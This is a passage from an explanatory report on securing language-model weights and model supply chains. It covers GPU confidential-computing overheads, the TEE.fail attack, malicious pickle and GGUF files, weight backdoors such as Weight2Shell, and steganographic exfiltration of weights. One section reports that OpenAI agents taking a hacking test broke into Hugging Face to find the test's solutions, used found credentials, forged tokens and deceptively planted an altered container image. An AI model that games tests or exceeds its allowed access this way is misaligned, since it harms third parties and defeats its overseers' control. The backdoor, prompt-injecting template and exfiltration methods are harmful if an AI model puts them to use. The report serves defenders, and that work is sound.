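*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure for Nvidia's Hopper generation, putting the overhead of confidential mode below 7% for most typical queries. The tests covered three models on a single H100 or H200 with vLLM 0.5.4, and no request was longer than 1,500 tokens, including the answer. With one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.9% of its speed on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200, while a compressed 70-billion-parameter model lost almost none on the H100. Confidential mode slows the transfers between CPU and GPU, not the calculations, so a model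 that calculates for longer loses a smaller share of its speed. The first token took 18 to 26% longer with the two smaller models, a delay of only about 5 to 11 milliseconds.

Confidential computing can reduce throughput more on a busier server. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that total throughput fell by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model receiving 10 requests a second, and by 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model receiving 5. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first and then testing with real traffic. They didn't measure which part of the system caused the slowdown, so the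 difference between the two studies' results remains unexplained.

Operators who keep swapping models in and out of one GPU lose the most performance to confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which throughput on an H100 was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because each swap in that mode sends a whole model through the encrypted link.

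For Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3% on well-configured B200s but 30 to 40% with standard software. Much of the difference comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. Each took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and vLLM sent about 185 of them per generation step. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, which cut throughput by a third. Recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a unit avoids most of this delay. Another engine, SGLang, lost up to 39% because the GPU had to wait while each new token travelled back to the CPU. Moving that transfer into the background reduced the loss to under 1% in most single-GPU tests.

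Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. A 229-billion-parameter model slowed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when it wrote long answers, but by 14% on eight when answers were only 256 tokens long. Training slowed by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but their results are close to the 2% that Nvidia claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and they published the configurations that did badly.

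Loading is slower too. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6. A 140 GB model would therefore take 40 seconds to load instead of 3, which hardly matters on a server that runs for weeks. Splitting a model across several machines is a bigger problem, because confidential mode on these GPUs blocks direct transfers between the network card and GPU memory. It also disables detailed GPU profiling, since the measurements could reveal protected data, and this makes slowdowns harder to diagnose.

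### How TEE.fail extracted a signing key

On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, disclosed an attack that can fake the CPU's attestation report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the interposer they built, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets a recording device capture the traffic. Their setup cost less than $1,000, compared with the roughly $170,000 given by an earlier project, and they made it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

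The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel. The interposer reads only one of the server's many memory channels, so the researchers changed the kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the CPU to send the data to memory instead of keeping it in its cache. A dishonest host already has this control, and the physical work is quick. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes three minutes for the attack, while the Ritual engineer's essay gives about 15.

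Everything that passes through the interposer is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can see when the data repeats without being able to read it. The researchers used this instead of breaking the cipher.

That was enough to recover a secret number used in signing. To calculate a signature quickly, the program first fills a table with precomputed results. It then works through the secret number a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which entry to read. The researchers recorded the scrambled form of each entry as the program wrote the table. When the same scrambled bytes appeared again, they knew which entry the program had read, and so what the bits were. If a program handled 4 bits at a time, for example, its table would have 16 entries, and 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit number.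 The researchers needed to watch only one signature to obtain the key.

Encryption that produced different bytes at every write would have hidden when data repeated. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel adopted deterministic encryption in the server version to protect up to 1 TB.

### Why the GPU's report didn't help

The researchers extracted a provisioning certification key from a server with Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". Intel certifies one of these keys for each server, and the server uses it to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. With the extracted key, the researchers could sign a report about any software on any computer, and the report would pass Intel's checks even if the computer had no TEE.

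The TEE.fail attack took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as the attacker's own, so it didn't need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. Normally, trusted software inside the CPU's TEE checks that the report belongs to the GPU it is using. Once the attacker could forge the CPU's report, there was no trusted software to make that check.

In the deployment described above, the key server would then receive a valid signature, approved measurements and a genuine GPU report. It would release the data key to an ordinary program, which could decrypt the weights and save them. The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications without any protection, one of them a chat frontend for a language model, but they didn't go as far as stealing a model. Both applications used dstack, a tool from Phala Network, which employed several of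 the researchers behind the 7% figure.

A thief has to open only one server. The thief can then remove the interposer and keep using the stolen key, including on other machines, until the people who check reports stop accepting it.

Protecting the attestation keys wouldn't be enough, because the team also took an application's private key directly from an Intel TEE and signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Model weights may be vulnerable too, at least while they are in the CPU's memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

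### Who can accept the vendors' answer

Neither AMD nor Intel treats TEE.fail as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel (2025) takes the same position on its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. _PAL*M_ (2026), a system for attesting facts about models, also excludes attacks on the memory bus. Schneier disagrees with the vendors and argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

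The vendors' answer is good enough for an organisation that runs its own servers in a locked room. A hospital like Bonn would use a TEE mainly to protect against a remote intruder who took over the host, and that intruder can't attach an interposer. An insider who could reach the server would have no reason to steal the weights, since anyone may download them. The prompts would still be worth stealing, but there are easier ways to get them, such as using an administrator's password.

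It is also adequate for most companies that rent from a large cloud provider, whose data centres have guards and biometric locks. However, a customer who accepts it still relies on the provider's physical security, and TEEs were meant to reduce reliance on the provider. The customer also needs to know that the machine is in that data centre. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's standard TDX reports carried no Google signature to prove this, so a forged report from someone's basement could look the same. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, but the customer then has to trust Microsoft software that is hard to check.

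The answer fails for a laboratory that wants to put secret weights on machines it has no reason to trust, such as a customer's servers or those of a small hosting company. The likely thief there owns the building, controls the kernel and can spend weeks with the hardware. Nvidia promotes its technology for roughly this purpose. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a third generation, on the Rubin architecture, that would let frontier developers spread models "across global infrastructure". A better GPU can't by itself fix weak memory encryption in the CPU, so the laboratory would still need to know who can open the servers.

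Existing processors are unlikely to be fixed. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. Intel does offer an integrity-protection mode, but recommends it for defending against attacks that redirect memory addresses, whereas TEE.fail only observes memory traffic.

The remaining defences concern where a server is. A key server can accept only listed CPUs known to be in secure buildings, which would make a key stolen from any other machine useless. Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can identify the machines they control. It has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that a particular CPU is in its custody. The Ritual engineer considers this the most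 important development of its kind, but the tools weren't yet available when the essay appeared. A signed statement also can't stop the operator's own technician from fitting an interposer.

### CloakLM: scrambling the layout

*CloakLM* describes a cheaper defense that needs no special hardware. It protects against someone who can copy raw data from GPU memory or the PCIe link between CPU and GPU, but can't see how the engine has arranged the data. It assumes that the host, its operating system and its drivers are honest, while confidential computing assumes the opposite.

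Raw copies are normally useful to a thief because PyTorch and vLLM store weights in continuous stretches, in the order the model uses them. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights among 2 MB pages of GPU memory, and it can move them again later. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down copying. The engine keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model still gives the same answers.

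The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they copied the GPU's memory and reassembled up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time. They also simulated a device that records PCIe traffic. Scrambling reduced the stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing because the model was a small classifier that chose between two answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about large language models.

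CloakLM added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte of weights, or 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Shuffling did not slow answers if it was rare, for example once every 1,500 generation steps.

The protection is much weaker than encryption because the weights are still readable in memory. Anyone who takes over the host can read the map or the model itself. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes, which is still quick. The thief can then spend months trying to reconstruct the model, whereas good encryption would make the copy useless without the key.

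Putting the pages back in order may also be easier than the tests suggest. The tests used a fairly simple attack that looks for continuous stretches and tries different orders, and a thief who knew about CloakLM could design a better one. The numbers inside each 2 MB page keep their order, so if the stolen model is an open-weight model with some further training, most pages will probably resemble pages of the public version, and the thief could match them one by one. *CloakLM* says it aims to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It may be worth using on GPUs without a confidential mode, but an owner who learns that someone has copied the memory should treat the weights as stolen.

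## Checking downloaded models: the Hugging Face intrusion and malicious files

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs the files its developer released, unaltered. Most of these models come from Hugging Face, which runs the main public store of models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's solutions. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production workers, the server programs that process uploaded datasets. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were active in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

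### Could the agents have altered stored models?

The agents could probably have altered some files on Hugging Face. OpenAI says one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access, which normally lets the holder replace files in an account's repositories. Another agent used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token, then downloaded a private file from a user's account. That agent only read data, but a system that accepts a forged token for reading may also accept one for writing.

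Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small web applications that users host on the site), according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. On 27 July the company published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no altered models.

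The evidence against tampering is stronger for Hugging Face's software than for the models it stores. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that published packages and container images matched their expected hashes, and that a review found no unauthorised code changes. OpenAI adds that the agents modified one private source repository and proposed a change, which never reached production. The July disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face looked for altered models. The site keeps each model in a Git repository, which records every change, so the company could have searched those records. But a change made with a stolen credential looks like the owner's work, so only the owner can tell that it isn't.

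In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but it didn't ask them to check their models or download them again. An organisation that had recorded its models' hashes before the intrusion could have compared them with the hashes of the current files to see whether any had changed.

#### The model that helped the defenders

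Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to detect the attack and understand its scope. Hugging Face's disclosure supports only the claim about scope. The company's monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model, had already flagged the intrusion. Staff then asked hosted models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to noze, the hosted models were Claude Opus and Fable.

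The team therefore ran GLM-5.2, the model that Pegatron hosts for its developers, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. GLM-5.2 helped decode data that the agents had disguised. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the team recovered after decoding this data. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they have an emergency. All these accounts originate with Hugging Face, whose business depends on open-weight models, but the details are specific and the advice is sensible.

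### What a model download contains

A model download is usually a folder with several kinds of file:

- The weights take up nearly all the space. Large models split them across dozens of files.
- The configuration gives the number of layers, their sizes and other facts the engine needs to assemble the model.
- The tokenizer files list the model's tokens and the rules for splitting text into them.
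- The chat template arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and earlier answers into the single text that the model reads.
- Some downloads include Python code, usually because the model has an unusual design that standard software doesn't support. Hugging Face's own library runs this code only if the user allows it.

A chat template is a small program, usually written in a template language called Jinja, although it looks like a settings file. A malicious one can add hidden instructions to every prompt without touching the weights. It can also attack an engine that doesn't restrict what templates may do. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a common way to run GGUF models from Python, rendered templates without such restrictions, so a template could run commands on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a similar weakness. They put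 a Jinja expression into a dataset's configuration, and the company's worker processes executed it.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

The file format determines how much power a weight file has over the program that loads it.

| Format | What the file holds | What it can make the loading program do | Remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .bin, .pt or .pth) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Call functions, including ones that run commands | Malicious instructions, unless the loader restricts them |
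| Safetensors | A list of arrays, then their numbers | Read numbers into memory | Bugs in the loader, malicious files in the same folder |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and usually a chat template | Read data and render the template | Bugs in the loader, malicious templates, data hidden after the weights |

Loading a pickled model can run malicious code, as could loading the pickle messages that vLLM's machines once exchanged. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default refuses to call functions outside an approved list when it loads a model. Earlier versions offered this protection as an option, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file run code even with the option on.

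#### Why scanners miss malicious pickles

Hugging Face scans uploads with tools such as PickleScan, which looks for calls to dangerous functions. The scanner has to open a file the way the victim's software will, and attackers exploit any difference. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes nullifAI, a technique that hid pickles from PickleScan by compressing them with 7z instead of the ZIP format that PyTorch normally uses. PyTorch can't open a 7z archive by itself, so the victim has to unpack the file or run a script that does. Tech Jack Solutions says the attack reportedly affected hundreds of models, but it doesn't attribute that figure to any research team.

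The security company ReversingLabs had already described nullifAI in February 2025. It found that the files were also deliberately broken partway through. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious code at the start ran before Python reached the damaged part. PickleScan failed on the damaged file and didn't report the code.

Better scanners can catch these particular tricks, but Python has so many functions that a list of the dangerous ones is never complete. Refusing pickles altogether is simpler. If a model exists only as a pickle, the operator can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection and no secrets, then erase that machine.

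#### What a safer format leaves open

A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute. It begins with a header that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader can check the header by arithmetic. For example, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. GGUF files can't specify a function to call either, but Ollama leaked memory because it didn't make the equivalent check on them.

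Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no way to make it run code. The firm did find that the library accepted files that were also valid in another format, and the developers fixed this. Safetensors files can no longer contain gaps or extra data at the end.

Attackers have hidden malware in extra data at the end of GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, called Mir2k, the attacker placed a program for remotely controlling Windows computers after the weights. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model printed a command to unpack the program.

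The number of victims is probably lower than the title suggests. A download doesn't mean anyone ran the command, and a Windows program normally wouldn't work on a Linux GPU server. However, a coding agent with permission to run commands might be easier to fool than a person, and Düzgün found another campaign that aimed to hijack such agents. The figure of five in three million also includes only what this scan could recognise.

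### From the publisher to the GPU host

Three tools help an operator control which files reach the engine: hashes, pinned revisions and signatures.

A hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so files whose hashes match are, in practice, identical. But a hash copied from the download page gives little protection against an intruder who controls that page, because the intruder can replace the hash along with the file.

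Hugging Face's software downloads the newest version of a repository by default, but a user can pin a revision, which means requesting one exact version. Git gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so requesting that identifier returns the same files every time. An organisation that had pinned the original version of a Mir2k model would still have had the hidden program, but not the later template that told people how to unpack it.

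A signature proves who vouched for the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard way to sign models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the download and signs the whole list, so changing the chat template invalidates the signature. Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service. When a publisher logs in to an account such as GitHub, Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and it records the signature in a public log. Anyone checking a signature has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model with their own account.

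Suppose a hospital wants to put a new model on an isolated server like Bonn's. It could use these tools as follows:

1. The developer hashes the files, signs the list of hashes and publishes everything on Hugging Face.
2. A hospital employee downloads one exact revision to an intake machine, which can reach the internet but holds no patient data.
3. The intake machine checks that the signature comes from the developer's known identity, which the hospital looked up somewhere other than the download page. It then hashes each file and compares the results with the signed list.
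4. The machine rejects pickles, Python code and any file that isn't on the list. An employee reads the chat template and tests the model in a container with no network connection.
5. Two people approve the model. The hospital copies it to an internal registry, a store that only a few staff can change, and signs the list of hashes with its own key.
6. The GPU host requests the files from the registry by hash and checks the hospital's signature. It stores them in a folder that the engine can read but not change, and starts the engine with automatic downloads and outside code turned off.

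infosecge, an anonymous security site, likewise recommends pinning models by commit or SHA-256 hash and keeping an internal registry of approved ones. Hashing doesn't take long. At 2 GB a second, a server would need just under three minutes for a 336 GB model like the one at Bonn. The host should check the copy that the engine will actually load, and nobody should be able to change it between the check and loading. The Nvidia toolkit flaw of July 2026 came from exactly this kind of gap.

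An attacker with one of the 14 credentials the OpenAI agents found might have been able to replace a model and its published hash. The attacker couldn't have produced the developer's signature without also controlling the developer's signing key or account. But many developers sign releases automatically, so an intruder who controls the system that builds and signs them may get a valid signature on a malicious model.

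The internal registry can also be a target. During the same set of tests, an agent used deception to get an altered container image saved in OpenAI's package store under a trusted image's name. Machines requesting the image by name could have received the altered version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Checking the image against the correct hash could have allowed a machine to reject it. This is why the GPU host in the example requests files by hash and checks a signature whose key isn't stored in the registry.

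Converted models are harder to trace. If someone quantises a model or turns it into a GGUF file, the hashes of the weight files change and the developer's signature no longer applies. The operator can convert the model inside the hospital and sign the result, or trust whoever converted it, as many people who download GGUF files do without realising it.

A valid signature offers little protection if the publisher is untrustworthy. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) links to the company's report of malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a trending Hugging Face repository with more than 200,000 downloads in a day. A signature would have proved that Open-OSS published the files, and a hash would have proved that every victim got the same ones, but neither would have shown that the code was malicious.

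### Weight2Shell and backdoors in the weights

The harmful behaviour can also be in the weights. A backdoored model acts normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. It can be a valid safetensors file with no code in it, and if the publisher made the backdoor, the hashes and signature will be correct.

Backdoors used to require training the model, but attackers can now make them by editing its weights. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers backdoored AI agents by changing a handful of dormant neurons. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to backdoor models that read images. The agents edited the weights without training the models, and designed a visual trigger that people can't see. The attack worked 93 to 100% of the time on content moderation and 78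 to 100% on reading text from images. The models stayed accurate on ordinary images, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the change.

If a thief edited a model this way after its developer had signed it, the signature check would fail. The check wouldn't detect a backdoor that the developer, or someone who converted the model, had added before signing.

*Weight2Shell*, which the security company CertiK presented in November 2026, describes weights that use the hardware itself as the trigger. They stay dormant on an Nvidia GPU, but the same files run a shell command, an instruction to the operating system, on a Mac with an Apple chip.

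The attack depends on rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of calculations varies between chips and between programs, but the tiny discrepancies normally don't matter.

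CertiK found a reliably reproducible discrepancy between an Nvidia A100 and a Mac, and traced it through a single neuron, a unit of the model that combines numbers and passes on a result. The researchers used the discrepancy as a gate that behaved differently on the two machines. They first tested whether the gate could change the model's refusal to answer a question. They then trained the model to request a tool, and trained the gate to suppress that request on the A100. The gate did not suppress the request on the Mac.

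An auditor who tested this model only on an Nvidia GPU could try any number of prompts and never see the harmful request. CertiK therefore advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. The hospital should run the step 4 tests on the same type of GPU as the final server, with the same engine, settings and precision, and repeat them after changing any of these. An engine that serves many users at once may also order its calculations differently from one that serves a single tester, so the tests should include a realistic load. This variation could also make such a backdoor less reliable for the attacker, because the gate works only if the discrepancy stays the same.

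CertiK sells security audits, and a demonstration on two machines doesn't show that attackers are using the method or that it works between two models of Nvidia GPU. Testing a model on the same hardware that will run it wouldn't catch every backdoor, since an attacker can choose a trigger, such as a rare phrase, that no tester thinks to try.

The operator can still limit what a backdoor can do. Weight2Shell works through an agent's tools, as The Hacker News explains in *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). On a server like Synacktiv's, which has no tools to carry out the model's request, the command would only appear as text. An operator who needs an agent can require a person to approve each command or allow only a short list of harmless ones. Outbound blocking like Bonn's would make it harder for a command that got through to send data out.

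## Limiting how fast weights can leave: Anthropic's bandwidth controls

The hospital server in Bonn can block nearly all outbound connections because its users are inside the hospital. A company that sells access to a secret model can't, since its answers have to leave the data centre. But a 500-token answer is only about 2 KB of text, so a 1 TB model is as big as 500 million answers. A limit on outbound traffic can therefore leave room for customers' answers and still make stealing the weights slow.

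### The controls Anthropic announced

In May 2025 Anthropic announced a limit of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4. It was part of a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it hadn't established that it was. A thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards that stop Claude from helping people make biological and other weapons.

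Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls as preliminary and gives no figure for the cap. Anthropic wants to make the cap so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. To set up the controls, the company also had to find out what data leaves its systems. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. A cap set in software is only as secure as the machine that enforces it, so some plans for defending weights against states limit the physical connection instead.

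Two other controls make the weights harder to reach. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A thief who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on employees' devices, a practice called allowlisting, which blocks simpler malware. In all, it introduced more than 100 new controls. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

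Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these controls, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the 2026 rewrite turned some of the company's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. But Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections, including the security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, has co-written several studies of how to make weights harder to smuggle out.

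### People who can reach the servers

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate espionage teams. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-person approval system should still make theft harder for these insiders.

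Critics have argued that Anthropic probably doesn't meet this standard in the data centres it rents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude on their own machines. If an executive at one of these companies ordered a team to extract the weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers and might be able to alter the access records. The critics thought such a theft unlikely but pointed out that the standard covers corporate espionage and makes no exception for Anthropic's suppliers.

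Anthropic employees replied that the ASL-3 protections apply at the cloud companies too. They took the exclusion of sophisticated insiders to include people at those companies who have authorised access to the weights. On this reading, the standard still requires protection against a technician who has physical access to a server but isn't authorised to access the weights, and one employee said he believed the weights were well protected from such people. Another participant argued that large providers design their systems so that none of their staff can read customers' data, even if they have access to the building.

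Anthropic's wording supports the critics on who counts as an insider. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers it considers and deals with partners' data centres separately. It is harder to judge whether the weights are safe in those data centres, because Anthropic hasn't published the details of its arrangements with each partner. TEE.fail showed that physical access can defeat some hardware protections, but it didn't show that a team could extract Claude from these providers' servers. A bandwidth cap does little against attackers with physical access, who can remove a disk or attach a recording device instead of using the network.

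### How long a theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for thefts over the network. The paper assumes that an intruder controls the server and can read the weights but can't physically reach the machine. Defenders inspect outgoing traffic, so everything that leaves has to look like an ordinary answer. The intruder therefore opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. Hiding data inside innocent-looking data is called steganography.

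The time needed is the amount of data to steal divided by the amount that can leave each day:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- T is the number of days the theft takes.
- M is the size of the model in bits before compression.
- c is the fraction of that size that remains after compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
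- s is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

The value of c must be a fraction, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16. Entering 16 instead would make the theft look 256 times slower than it is.

The formula for the attacker's success assumes that defenders have the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day. Their chance of missing it on any one day is 1 − p. The attacker has to stay unnoticed for all T days, so the probability of success is (1 − p)^T.

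Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB, the attacker's accounts can receive 10 GB a day in total, every bit can carry stolen data and p is 1%. Without compression, the theft takes 100 days and has a 37% chance of success. With 16-fold compression, the attacker has to move only 62.5 GB, which takes 6.25 days and has a 94% chance of success.

Brown and colleagues apply the formula to a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters taking up 3.6 TB. They assume the attacker uses up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the service's 100 million daily users, and can hide data in up to a tenth of the traffic. The table shows how long the theft would take at those upper limits.

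| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success against a text-only service from 0.2% to 83%. A service that sends images, voice or video helps the attacker even more than compression does. An operator can reduce this risk by generating media on separate machines with only a low-bandwidth connection to the language model's server, so that only text has to leave that server.

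Even for text, a cap on total traffic can't be very tight on a popular service. With these figures, 100 million users would receive 3 TB of text a day, almost the size of the whole model. In the text-only case, the limited number of accounts and the difficulty of hiding data in the answers slow the attacker. Defenders therefore also need to look for fake accounts and check the answers for hidden data.

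The formula leaves out some factors that would help defenders. In practice, p would probably rise if the attacker sent more data, and compressing a large model on a hijacked server might attract attention.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Operators who quantise a model need the smaller version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. To test how much this helps a thief, Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to its closest match in a table of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After rebuilding the weights from the table, they trained the model further to repair the damage.

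They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. Compression reduced its weights from 16 bits each to 1.15. After repair training on 1 billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A version compressed to the same size with AQLM, a quantisation method for normal use, scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. A model given the same repair training from random weights scored 25.6%, so most of the recovered knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

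The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is only about 14-fold. Some of the damage also doesn't show up in the MMLU score. The model's average loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 3.28 to 3.69. It typically gave the correct token about a third less probability than before compression.

The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, and to 65.5% at 3 bits, about the same as with AQLM. But the researchers gave this model only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, so these results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

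Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, perhaps by 100-fold or more, but their evidence is weak. They compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would shrink it from 140 GB to less than 1 GB, and found that the weights were still close to the originals. They didn't run full tests of the compressed model, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee good answers. If the weights were independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, storing 0.1 bits for each could remove at most 13% of the squared error. The 160-fold result can therefore be right only if the weights contain a great deal of hidden repetition.

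Compression also helps a thief less if the operator has already quantised the model, because going from 4 bits to 1.15 makes it only 3.5 times smaller. If the 1 TB model in the example were already in a 4-bit format, stealing it would take 29 days instead of 6.25, with a 75% chance of success. An operator should still assume that a thief can compress the weights a lot. Sixteen-fold is a sensible figure for planning, although nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work well after that much compression.

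### Changing the weights to hinder or trace a thief

Operators can try to make their weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model so that its weights would be less similar to one another, but the weights became only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

They also tested repeatedly transforming the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Unlike CloakLM, which moves weights around in memory, this method changes the numbers themselves. They found that an attacker could undo much of the change with standard linear algebra. They recovered one layer with only tens of training steps, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

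The defence they recommend most is a forensic watermark, which helps an owner trace stolen weights but doesn't prevent the theft. The owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. Together, these changes encode a 128-bit label, which can record the data centre or server and the time. If the model turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the label to find out where the thief got it. In the experiment, marking one layer took 0.1 seconds on an A100. The researchers could still read the whole label after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

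The watermark experiment was a mild test. In the compression experiment, the thief discards most of the information in the weights and then trains the model on 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark experiment. The watermark was not tested against this treatment or against deliberate attempts to remove the label. The owner also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the label, and may never get one if the thief uses the model only in private.

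### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

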